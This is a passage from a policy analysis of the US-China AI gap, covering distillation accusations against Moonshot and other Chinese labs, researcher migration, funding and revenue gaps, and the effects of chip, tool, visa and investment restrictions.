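In the most specific dispute, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of drawing on Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

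Xia's reply rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but not late fine-tuning on some of them or earlier training on other Claude models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation. The security agencies nevertheless repeated it in September, asserting that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

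Independent commentators also disagree. The writer Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly played a part, probably mostly from Fable, but doesn't come close to explaining the whole model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers comes near the start of a long process of further training. Lambert's argument is stronger on timing, so if Claude helped K3 substantially, the help more likely came from older versions.

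Zvi also notes that K3's provisional ECI score was exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. If distilling Fable had suddenly improved K3, its score should have been above that trend. But the trend may already include years of distillation from other American models, so this doesn't show that K3 would have been as good without any distillation.

### Reasons to doubt the largest claims

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. The allegation also supports export controls, which Anthropic already favoured. In February, Anthropic argued that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models, so people are wrong to treat it as a sign that the controls don't work. Lambert has an interest on the other side, because he builds open models with the same technique.

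The exchange counts are more credible than the conclusions drawn from them. Anthropic can see its own traffic, though outsiders can't check how it identified the customers. It doesn't know what the labs did with the answers, or how good their models would have been without them. Some exchanges may have been ordinary work. The security agencies note that MiniMax used Claude to write and analyse MiniMax's own software, which would help its engineers without adding to its training data. Anthropic responds that the traffic it counted looked different from normal use.

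Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make a noticeable difference. Quantity alone doesn't show how much the exchanges helped, because 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's mathematical ability to the Qwen models. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, and it used some of the exchanges to grade answers or to reword politically sensitive ones. Lambert thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough exchanges to improve their models meaningfully. He still doubted that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could easily express its benefit as months of lag.

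Reinforcement learning also limits how much a lab can gain by copying another model. Most of the computing in this stage goes to generating attempts, which the model must make itself because it learns from its own mistakes. Lambert argues that as this stage has grown, fine-tuning on another model's answers has contributed less to the final result. He thinks such answers are still very useful when a lab enters a new field where it has few good examples, such as research-level physics. The strongest model's answers aren't always the best to train on, and researchers have sometimes found that training on another model's answers made a model worse.

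Distillation could also make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Epoch AI warns that a distilled model may do well on the skills it copied and less well elsewhere. If a lab collects mainly coding answers from another model, its own model's coding scores will rise faster than its general ability. K3 was uneven in roughly this way, excelling at web design while lagging in mathematics and hacking. But a lab that concentrated on coding without distilling would produce the same pattern.

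### What happened when safeguards tightened

The American companies strengthened their safeguards during 2026, which gave analysts a rough test of how much the outputs mattered. A source cited by The Business Times said the safeguards partly caused the delay of GLM-5.5. By December many Chinese developers had turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

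That switch shows that Chinese labs still wanted American outputs, but it doesn't show how much they gained from them. As Zvi says of Moonshot, a lab would do this even if it helped only a little. Chinese labs might lose more than the delays so far suggest if every American company shut them out, because they can partly replace Anthropic's answers with Google's.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even losing all access to American models' outputs would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent labs such as Moonshot most, because large companies have valuable data of their own, such as ByteDance's videos. Chinese open models are also becoming good enough that labs can train weaker models on their outputs. This can't provide skills that no Chinese model has, however, so the setback could last longer for the leading lab than for those behind it.

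### Is ordinary data scarce?

A shortage of raw text is probably not holding Chinese labs back. The public web contains much less Chinese than English, but Chinese developers can train on both. ARI notes that they face few obstacles on American websites, while many Chinese sites block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number. Chinese developers also face less legal risk. China had about 5 copyright lawsuits over AI training data in 2025, compared with at least 47 in the United States. The size of LongCat's training data also suggests that text is not scarce. The Alibaba team that used GPT-4 to generate training material wanted it in languages other than Chinese.

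ARI's other evidence of a Chinese advantage, the country's over a billion internet users and more than 700 million surveillance cameras, is less relevant to language models. More users produce more text, but street footage won't help a model learn to write software. ARI gives the United States the advantage in international company data, such as private code, financial records and business correspondence, which is more useful for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

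The shortage seems to be in this specialised material, which fits the complaints from Lambert's hosts and Liang about purchased data and labelling. Lambert says the hardest part of preparing examples is now often finding good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments. In 2024, Liang estimated that data problems doubled the compute Chinese labs needed. At the growth rates used above, that would set them back about three months. But his estimate was one person's guess, and it reflected how well the labs used their data as well as what data they had.

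Interconnected predicts that Chinese suppliers will fill this gap, because selling data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. This argument is more convincing for simple labelling than for complex training environments, whose designers need to understand both the task and how models learn.

Restrictions on chips and model access can worsen the data shortage, even though neither covers ordinary data. A lab with spare chips can have its own models write practice tasks, attempt them and check the results. Anthropic says Chinese labs also used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning and answers to copy. A lab that loses both its spare chips and its access to Claude must employ more people to do this work. More chips might not immediately free DeepSeek's researchers from labelling, though, because Liang considered time the limit. If he is right, part of the shortage would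 remain even if Washington and the American companies lifted every restriction.

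## Is it talent or money that limits Chinese labs?

By 2026 Liang Wenfeng had come to see money as a limit on DeepSeek. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Liang's remark that the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models" with the country's soaring AI spending. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) argues that the start-ups can compete with American models but have only about a tenth of the funding. Yao Shunyu, by contrast, worried most about researchers' reluctance to take risks.

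The evidence suggests China has plenty of capable AI researchers, though probably few who have worked on the largest training runs. Chinese start-ups had trouble raising money until 2026, when it became much easier.

### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The best long-run figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference. Using the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin, 29% were Chinese and 20% American. Of the Chinese researchers, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

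The sample included 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. But one of the 10 was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot. The lag depends on the best Chinese model, so one researcher who returns can matter more than dozens who stay abroad.

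The sample leaves out people who started their careers after 2019, who seem to be making different choices. At NeurIPS 2022, nearly half the authors were Chinese, and the share of all authors working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%. Taking "nearly half" as 48%, and assuming almost everyone at a Chinese institution was Chinese, about 58% of Chinese researchers were working in China (28 ÷ 48), up from 37% three years earlier. Few of those already in America had gone back, so most of the change probably came from people who never left China.

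China also trains more technical people than the United States. ARI cites projections of 77,000 Chinese doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 American ones, but few of those graduates will work on large language models. Citations are a better sign of quality, and China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). That count covers only published research, and the leading American labs now keep many of their methods secret.

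### Who built DeepSeek's models

A June 2026 Hoover Institution study traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only 80 had ever held an American affiliation. Chinese universities and companies can evidently train people to build a model close to the frontier.

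Foreign experience may be more common among the researchers DeepSeek relies on most. Of the 31 who worked on all seven papers, only 10 had purely Chinese careers. Some of the other 21 may have had no known affiliation, so the number with purely Chinese careers could be higher.

The study also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. This finding doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's. Anyone who helped write a DeepSeek paper is likely to live in China, so the study mostly sampled people who had returned. To learn how often Chinese researchers leave the United States, an analyst has to start with those who are there and track where they go, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

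### Pay, visas and travel

American labs pay researchers much more than Chinese labs do. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000 a year (14 monthly payments of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan). Epoch AI says the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power. But its dollar figures imply a rate of 7 yuan to the dollar (1.4 million yuan ÷ $200,000), which is close to the market exchange rate. Many things cost less in China, so the difference in what these salaries can buy is probably less than twofold.

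A Chinese start-up could hardly match American offers to the most sought-after researchers. ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million in the United States, while Chinese government recruitment schemes offer signing bonuses of more than $400,000. The start-up could still attract researchers who wanted to live in China or run their own team.

American policy has meanwhile made it harder for researchers to come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays since 2018 and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also mentions a new $100,000 fee on visas for skilled foreigners. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. These figures imply a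 fall of only about 45% before then. They cover people from every country, and the accompanying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so part of the fall could come from more people leaving.

Visa restrictions could easily help Chinese labs. Suppose 100 talented Chinese researchers want to study in the United States, and 90 of them would stay there if admitted. Admitting them eventually gives China 10 people with American training, while keeping them out gives Chinese employers 100 people to choose from, provided they all stay in China. The restriction slows Chinese AI only if returning researchers would have contributed, on average, more than ten times as much as those who never left. Yang Zhilin may have contributed that much, but the average returning researcher probably doesn't.

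Beijing has advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. This makes them harder for American companies to recruit, but it also gives them fewer chances to learn what American labs are doing. No study seems to have measured either effect.

### Does experience depend on chips?

The number of graduates is a poor measure of a rarer skill, running a training job on tens of thousands of chips. According to ARI, this work includes supplying power and cooling, recovering from failures, and writing the low-level code that lets thousands of connected chips run in parallel. Some of these problems appear only at large scale, so engineers learn to solve them mainly by taking part in large runs.

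Engineers learn to manage large training runs by working on them, so a country with fewer chips will train fewer such engineers. If each large run gives 20 engineers the necessary experience, a lab with enough compute for one run a year would need five years to train 100, while a lab with enough for four would need 15 months. DeepSeek had about 36,000 Nvidia and Huawei chips in July 2026, so nobody could have learned there how to use 100,000 at once. A shortage of experienced engineers in 2026 could be partly a delayed effect of the chip shortage in earlier years.

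ARI lists access to advanced compute among the reasons elite researchers choose the United States, so part of America's lead in talent may come from its lead in chips.

Chinese labs can get some of this experience by hiring from abroad, as Tencent did when Yao joined from OpenAI. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent's Martin Lau told analysts that the company had rebuilt its Hunyuan team from nothing and brought it into China's top tier in less than a year. Lau was praising his own staff, and reaching the top tier in China is easier than catching up with OpenAI. Some of the team may also have come from Chinese rivals, which would help Tencent without adding to China's supply of experienced researchers. Still, a company with enough money and chips seems able to assemble a good team quickly.

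A general shortage of talent is unlikely to be the cause of most of Chinese labs' lag behind American labs. If it were, Chinese labs should get less out of each chip, but their lag is somewhat shorter than their compute would predict. This doesn't prove that their researchers are as good, because training on American models' outputs could also explain the shorter lag.

### How large is the funding gap?

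In the most often quoted comparison, from Stanford HAI, American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion (Fortune, 2026). This comparison overstates the gap in two ways.

The comparison of private investment leaves out state money. Stanford HAI notes that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private total for 2025 would reduce the American advantage from 23-fold to 14-fold, although the funds' spending has probably varied a lot from year to year.

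The private investment figure also leaves out a larger sum, which is what large companies spend from their own profits and borrowing. The credit-rating agency Moody's put capital spending by China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025, five times the private investment figure, according to Caixin Global (2026). It expected them to spend $140 billion to $165 billion in each of the next two years. ByteDance alone planned to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

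Estimates for 2026 show a smaller gap. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* compared funding for Chinese start-ups with funding for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though its figures came from two sources that used different methods. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimated spending on AI infrastructure.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
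|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Start-up funding, first quarter of 2026 | $172 billion (three labs) | $16.2 billion (all AI start-ups) | 11 |
| Annualised AI revenue, 2026 | $105 billion (two labs) | $11 billion (six companies) | 10 |
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |

The last row is the most relevant to compute. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, by Epoch AI's count, and spends about a sixth as much. At face value, lower spending explains most of the compute gap, and lifting the chip controls would not close it.

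But the chip controls could have caused part of the spending gap, since companies don't budget for chips they can't buy. The comparison is also rough because the compute figure covers several years of purchases and the spending figure covers one.

Chinese spending more than doubled in 2026, so the large companies could find more money when they wanted to, but it strained their finances. In the first half of the year, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of −16 billion yuan, down from 170 billion a year earlier, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises Rhodium Group's work. American companies borrow more easily. Five of the largest raised a net $163 billion of debt in the same six months.

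### Why Chinese labs earn less

Revenue helps to determine how much a lab can spend year after year. Epoch AI found that six Chinese companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but the six are very different businesses. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives annualised figures of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out money that AI brings in through advertising and other services.

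A chip shortage can reduce a lab's revenue by limiting how many customers it serves, but low prices would keep revenue down even with enough chips. About 6% of the people using MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them, similar to the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who paid. But MiniMax's standard video-generation plan cost as little as 55 yuan ($8), compared with at least $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

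Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies sell the same model. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, twelve competitors were offering it. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

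Lifting the chip controls would not by itself change these prices or bring those customers back. But labs may publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, according to 张. If it had far more chips, it might keep its models closed and sell all the access itself.

### What American investment rules can explain

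The Treasury rule on outbound investment took effect on 2 January 2025. Venture funding for Chinese AI fell only slightly that year, from $11.0 billion in 2024 to $10.5 billion, according to PitchBook (2026), and the number of deals rose from 917 to 1,013. If the rule had caused a severe shortage of capital, funding should have fallen sharply.

Funding had fallen much more earlier, from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021 to $12.1 billion in 2022, before President Biden signed the order behind the rule in August 2023. It then fell to $7.8 billion in 2023. Some American investors may have pulled out early because they expected restrictions, so the small change in 2025 doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, but something else must have caused much of the decline.

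Chinese state money had also become much more important by then. China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026) reports that state-linked investors provided more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, up from 79% in 2021. These figures cover every industry, and the share in AI seems to be much lower. ifeng reports that state funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, though state-linked investors supplied 47% in chips and servers.

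*China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) argues that American pressure is fuelling the funding boom. But state investors might not offer everything that American ones did, such as contacts abroad. They could also prefer safer projects, which would worsen the caution that Lin Junyang and Yao described.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the rule's effect could fade. According to ifeng, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised only about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. Suppose American investors would have provided another 9 billion, and that a lab's compute is proportional to the money it raises. The extra money would have doubled the labs' compute, which is worth about three months of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. In the first eight months of 2026, though, the same four labs raised 179 billion yuan ($27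 billion) from private investors and share sales. An extra 9 billion would then have increased their funds by 5%, which is worth about a week.

### What followed the Zhipu and MiniMax listings

Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Both had been losing more than $10 for every $1 they earned, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Caixin Global (2025) reported that, as costs rose, several other start-ups had already given up developing their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Money therefore helped determine which labs kept developing these models, an effect that a study of only the surviving labs would miss.

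The listings test whether money was the binding constraint. If it was, new funds should have brought more compute and better models. If chips were, the money should have gone unspent or toward higher prices.

Zhipu does seem to have obtained more compute afterwards. Its annualised revenue rose about 22-fold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Even if higher prices and better software had let each chip earn five times as much, Zhipu would have needed more than four times as many chips to serve its customers. It probably needed more than that, because installing models on customers' own computers fell from 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. MiniMax was recruiting people to build data centres by June.

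Zhipu then released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, and started work on the much larger GLM-5.5. In October, GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models for hacking skills, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A lack of money had probably held Zhipu back in 2025.

But the listings may not have caused the improvement. Customers were rapidly adopting AI for programming, and that revenue could have paid for more chips even if Zhipu had stayed private. Most of the new compute may also have gone to serving customers rather than training models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 without listing, but it isn't a good comparison because it was also raising money. Its valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026.

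Zhipu's extra funding did not clearly bring it closer to the American frontier. Estimates put GLM-5.3 at least as far behind in hacking as GLM-5.2. Anonymous sources attributed GLM-5.5's delay to American restrictions rather than a lack of money. One explanation is that after the funding boom, money was no longer the constraint and something else limited Zhipu's progress.

By then, investors were valuing Chinese labs at higher multiples of revenue than American ones. Rhodium Group estimated, according to ifeng, that Zhipu was worth about 46 times its annualised revenue, Moonshot 50 times and DeepSeek 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. DeepSeek then raised nearly $16 billion more in October, partly from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. That was more than twice what it had raised by the time Liang said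 it couldn't afford the largest models. The new funding is still less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in six months, so Liang could be right that DeepSeek needs more money, even though investors are eager to provide it.

### What Tencent's spending shows

Tencent had far more money to spend than the start-ups. It paid 65.1 billion yuan (about $9.8 billion) for capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 226% from a year earlier, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Its borrowing rose from 251 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380 billion, and it moved from net cash into net debt. It also owned 505 billion yuan of shares in listed companies, so it could have raised much more.

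Yet Lau, who expected Tencent's next model to be late, said less advanced compute was available whether Chinese companies rented it or built it overseas, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. If he meant data centres abroad in both cases, the remote-access rule could explain both limits, because it also covers chips in large foreign data centres that Chinese companies own.

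Tencent seems to have had money but been unable to buy all the advanced chips it wanted. This suggests that chips have been its binding constraint, at least since November.

Higher prices are another possible explanation. Lau said equipment was expensive in 2026, would stay so in 2027, and should become much cheaper in 2028. If prices had doubled over the year, Tencent's 226% rise in payments would have bought only 63% more equipment (3.26 ÷ 2 = 1.63). High world demand for AI chips could cause such a shortage without any restriction, and would affect American companies too. But it would not explain why Lau expected training to suffer as soon as Washington changed its rules.

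James Mitchell said on the same call that Tencent had signed the long-term contracts it wanted, and that its prepayments would therefore fall. So until the autumn, Tencent could apparently still buy a good deal of compute despite the chip controls. Its withdrawal from some of those contracts in November suggests that the new rule had made money less useful for getting advanced chips, though the prepayments alone aren't enough to work out how many chips Tencent lost.

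## Which restrictions are worth keeping when their separate effects are uncertain?

A government deciding whether to keep a restriction needs to know what would happen if it dropped that restriction and kept the others, not how much of the past slowdown the restriction caused. This is the restriction's last-in effect, and the restriction is worth keeping if that effect outweighs its drawbacks. Past effects can be a poor guide to future ones. Chip controls might have caused most of the slowdown up to 2025 and still add little by 2028, if Chinese chips are good enough by then. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has hardly had time to slow anything, but it may matter more from now on than older rules.

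The harm from retaliation is also hard to attribute to individual restrictions. The American package of December 2024 covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, advanced memory and 140 Chinese companies. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, as AIwire (2024) reported. Nobody outside Beijing can say which restriction provoked the ban, and Beijing might have kept it even if Washington had withdrawn one of them. Dropping a single restriction may therefore prevent much less harm than that restriction appears to cause.

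### What the restrictions cost the United States

Chip controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to CSIS, which presumes that most of it came from the H20. A complete ban would put about that much revenue at risk every year, but Nvidia would not lose all of it, because when chips are scarce it can usually sell the same production to someone else. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China.

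The remote-access rule costs data-centre operators business. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Other customers may take much of that capacity. Rents for Nvidia's B300 fell by 7% that autumn, and if operators rent out all of the capacity at that discount, they would lose about $0.9 billion (12.58 × 0.07). But some projects may never open. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (*No Red Flags*, 2026) cite reports that banks have paused loans for related data centres, and that Dell and Supermicro can't ship servers that customers in Southeast Asia have already ordered.

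Controls on chipmaking tools hurt one of the few industries in which American companies still do advanced manufacturing, the Asia Society points out. Foreign rivals can take the lost sales unless their governments impose similar limits, and some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to do so, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such pressure strains alliances. Washington gave up the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from partners and allies, Morrison Foerster notes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

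Retaliation could cost more than all the lost sales. The Asia Society expects the US government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to duplicate part of the supply chains for critical minerals and rare earths. China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to ARI. But the United States might have wanted to reduce that dependence anyway, so only part of the spending counts as a cost of the AI restrictions.

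The United States loses researchers when it restricts visas. Most of the people turned away would probably have stayed, as 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample did.

The investment rule costs Americans returns. Moonshot's valuation rose about 12-fold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so investors whom the rule kept out missed a large gain, though new shares would have diluted their stake. Investors in another start-up may lose everything. Companies that restrict access to their models lose Chinese customers and have to check all their other customers. The order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models also cut off Americans.

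### The case for stricter chip controls

Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that chip controls have substantially slowed China despite poor enforcement. He compares a country short of chips to a manufacturer with too few factories, which can still make one excellent product but can't make many copies, try many designs or support many competing firms. By his figures, the United States had 77% of the world's AI compute in 2025 and China had 12%, so he expected the controls to limit how widely China could use AI more than how good its best model was.

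Heim also expected China to match American models in 2025. Chinese models stayed at least four months behind all year on Epoch AI's index. Limited compute may therefore hold back the best models more than he thought, although his missed forecast alone is not enough to establish that chips were the reason.

Gregory Allen of CSIS thinks it plausible that without the controls, Chinese companies would already have overtaken American ones by early 2025. But he considers it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, however aggressive the controls. His claim about what would have happened without controls holds only if Chinese companies could have paid for far more chips. The large ones probably could have bought many more, but in 2026 American companies were still spending about six times as much on AI infrastructure, and the controls can account for only part of that difference.

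Both men attribute much of China's progress to leaks. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC unknowingly made chips for Huawei through a front company. Heim estimates that these chips gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s, more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China at the end of 2025.

Converting compute into time gives a rough estimate of how far ending chip smuggling and overseas rentals would set Chinese labs back. This assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year and that every Chinese lab loses the same share of its chips. ChinaTalk's median estimates put China's total at about 2.85 million H100-equivalents, including 452,000 smuggled chips. Without the smuggled chips, the total would be 2.39 million, and Chinese labs would eventually fall another 0.8 months behind. If smugglers had supplied 1.3 million, the top of ChinaTalk's range,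 the difference would be about two months. Losing all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, about 1.03 million, would also set the labs back about two months.

These are last-in effects, since the other restrictions stay in place. They are probably too low for the labs that matter most, because Moonshot depends on foreign rentals far more than the average Chinese chip user does.

Newer evidence also suggests that smuggling was substantial. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues infer that many imported servers contained AI chips because their average price was $350,000 to $450,000.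 They sell data on the chip industry and have not published all their evidence, but anyone can check the trade statistics.

Better enforcement can strain relations with China. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. If officials hold back whenever relations are good, the controls will be weaker than the written rules suggest.

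Anthropic defends chip controls by arguing that distillation explains much of China's progress under them. In doing so, it treats compute and the outputs of American models as at least partial substitutes. If they are, restricting either one makes the other more valuable to a Chinese lab, so the two restrictions should be kept or dropped together.

### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

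Some critics believe that chip controls have sped up Chinese AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1's release, argued that engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers had to. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, also argues that the controls have helped its Chinese rivals.

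The controls could have sped up Chinese labs only if the labs gained more from working efficiently than they lost in compute. In the earlier example, the controls cut Chinese labs' compute from a quarter of the American level to a tenth, so scarcity would need to have made them more than 2.5 times as efficient. Judging by the average lag between 2023 and 2025, Chinese labs made up for only about a twofold disadvantage in compute, including whatever they gained from distillation. Even if scarcity had produced that entire gain, the controls would still have slowed them slightly.

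The claim is more plausible for individual models. R1 seems to have needed about a seventh of the compute expected from normal progress, so scarcity would have to explain a 2.5-fold saving out of a sevenfold one. DeepSeek's methods also suit the chips it had. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of these methods make the most of the H800's slow connections between chips. American rules therefore probably influenced which methods DeepSeek developed. But with faster connections, its engineers might have spent the same effort on other improvements.

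DeepSeek had far less money than OpenAI, so it would have had to economise even without the controls. A fair test would compare Chinese labs with equally small labs that can buy any chip they can afford, such as Mistral in France. If the Chinese labs found more ways to save compute, the controls would explain the difference better than tight budgets would.

Labs with plenty of chips still have reason to use them efficiently. A lab that halves the compute needed for an experiment can run twice as many, whether it owns 10,000 chips or a million. According to CSIS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies put their efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models. CSIS considers DeepSeek's savings part of a long-standing trend and notes that American companies had already discovered some of the same methods DeepSeek used but hadn't published them.

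Scarcity probably steered Chinese research towards saving compute, which may have made up for some of the loss, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the controls made Chinese labs faster overall. The November rule offers another chance to test that claim. If Brookings is right, labs that lose the compute they rent abroad should report larger compute savings over the next year than labs with their own data centres.

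### Do chip controls strengthen Huawei?

The argument about Chinese chips is more convincing. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, argues that cutting China off from American suppliers gives Chinese companies a reason to replace them and a market to sell to. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese labs towards training models at home and running them abroad. That would bring Huawei customers for training, where its chips have been weakest.

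Beijing already wanted to replace American technology before the chip controls. According to CSIS, by 2020 the Chinese leadership had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was about to have TSMC make an advanced AI chip for it. American restrictions on Huawei that year cut it off from TSMC, and Nvidia got the business. Beijing has also held back Nvidia chips that Washington approved. So lifting the controls would not return the whole market to Nvidia.

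Extra demand helps Huawei quickly only if it can make more chips. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that about 20% of the Ascend chips from SMIC's factory worked fully, and that shortages of American equipment had limited production. Under those conditions, another million orders would mainly lengthen waiting lists and raise prices. Over several years, the extra revenue could pay for new factories, and higher production would give technicians more practice at reducing defects. Chip controls could therefore slow Chinese labs now but help them in the 2030s by strengthening Huawei, and a government has to decide how much it values each period.

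### Are tool controls worth more than chip controls?

ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking tools, especially those that the Netherlands and Japan also apply. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), by Christopher Miller in AI Frontiers, concludes that tool controls have greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking, but that chip controls have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. This finding is the best reason to treat the two kinds of control differently.

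IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that controls on chipmaking tools have significantly set back Chinese AI chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC would have received its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would otherwise have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about 1 million weakened Nvidia chips the year before.

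The controls limited quantity more than technology. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC in September 2023, although American rules aimed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres. Huawei's output has also grown. If both the commerce secretary's figure and Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips for 2026 are right, production will have risen more than sevenfold in a year. The secretary had a reason to give Congress a low number, since his department runs the controls.

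The conclusion about chip controls is weaker. Miller bases it mainly on benchmarks in which Chinese and American models scored about the same in early 2025, but a short lag is consistent with a large slowdown. He also judges each restriction by a different outcome. Tool controls affect AI models only by reducing the supply of chips. If having fewer chips barely slows the models, tool controls barely slow them either, however much they hurt SMIC.

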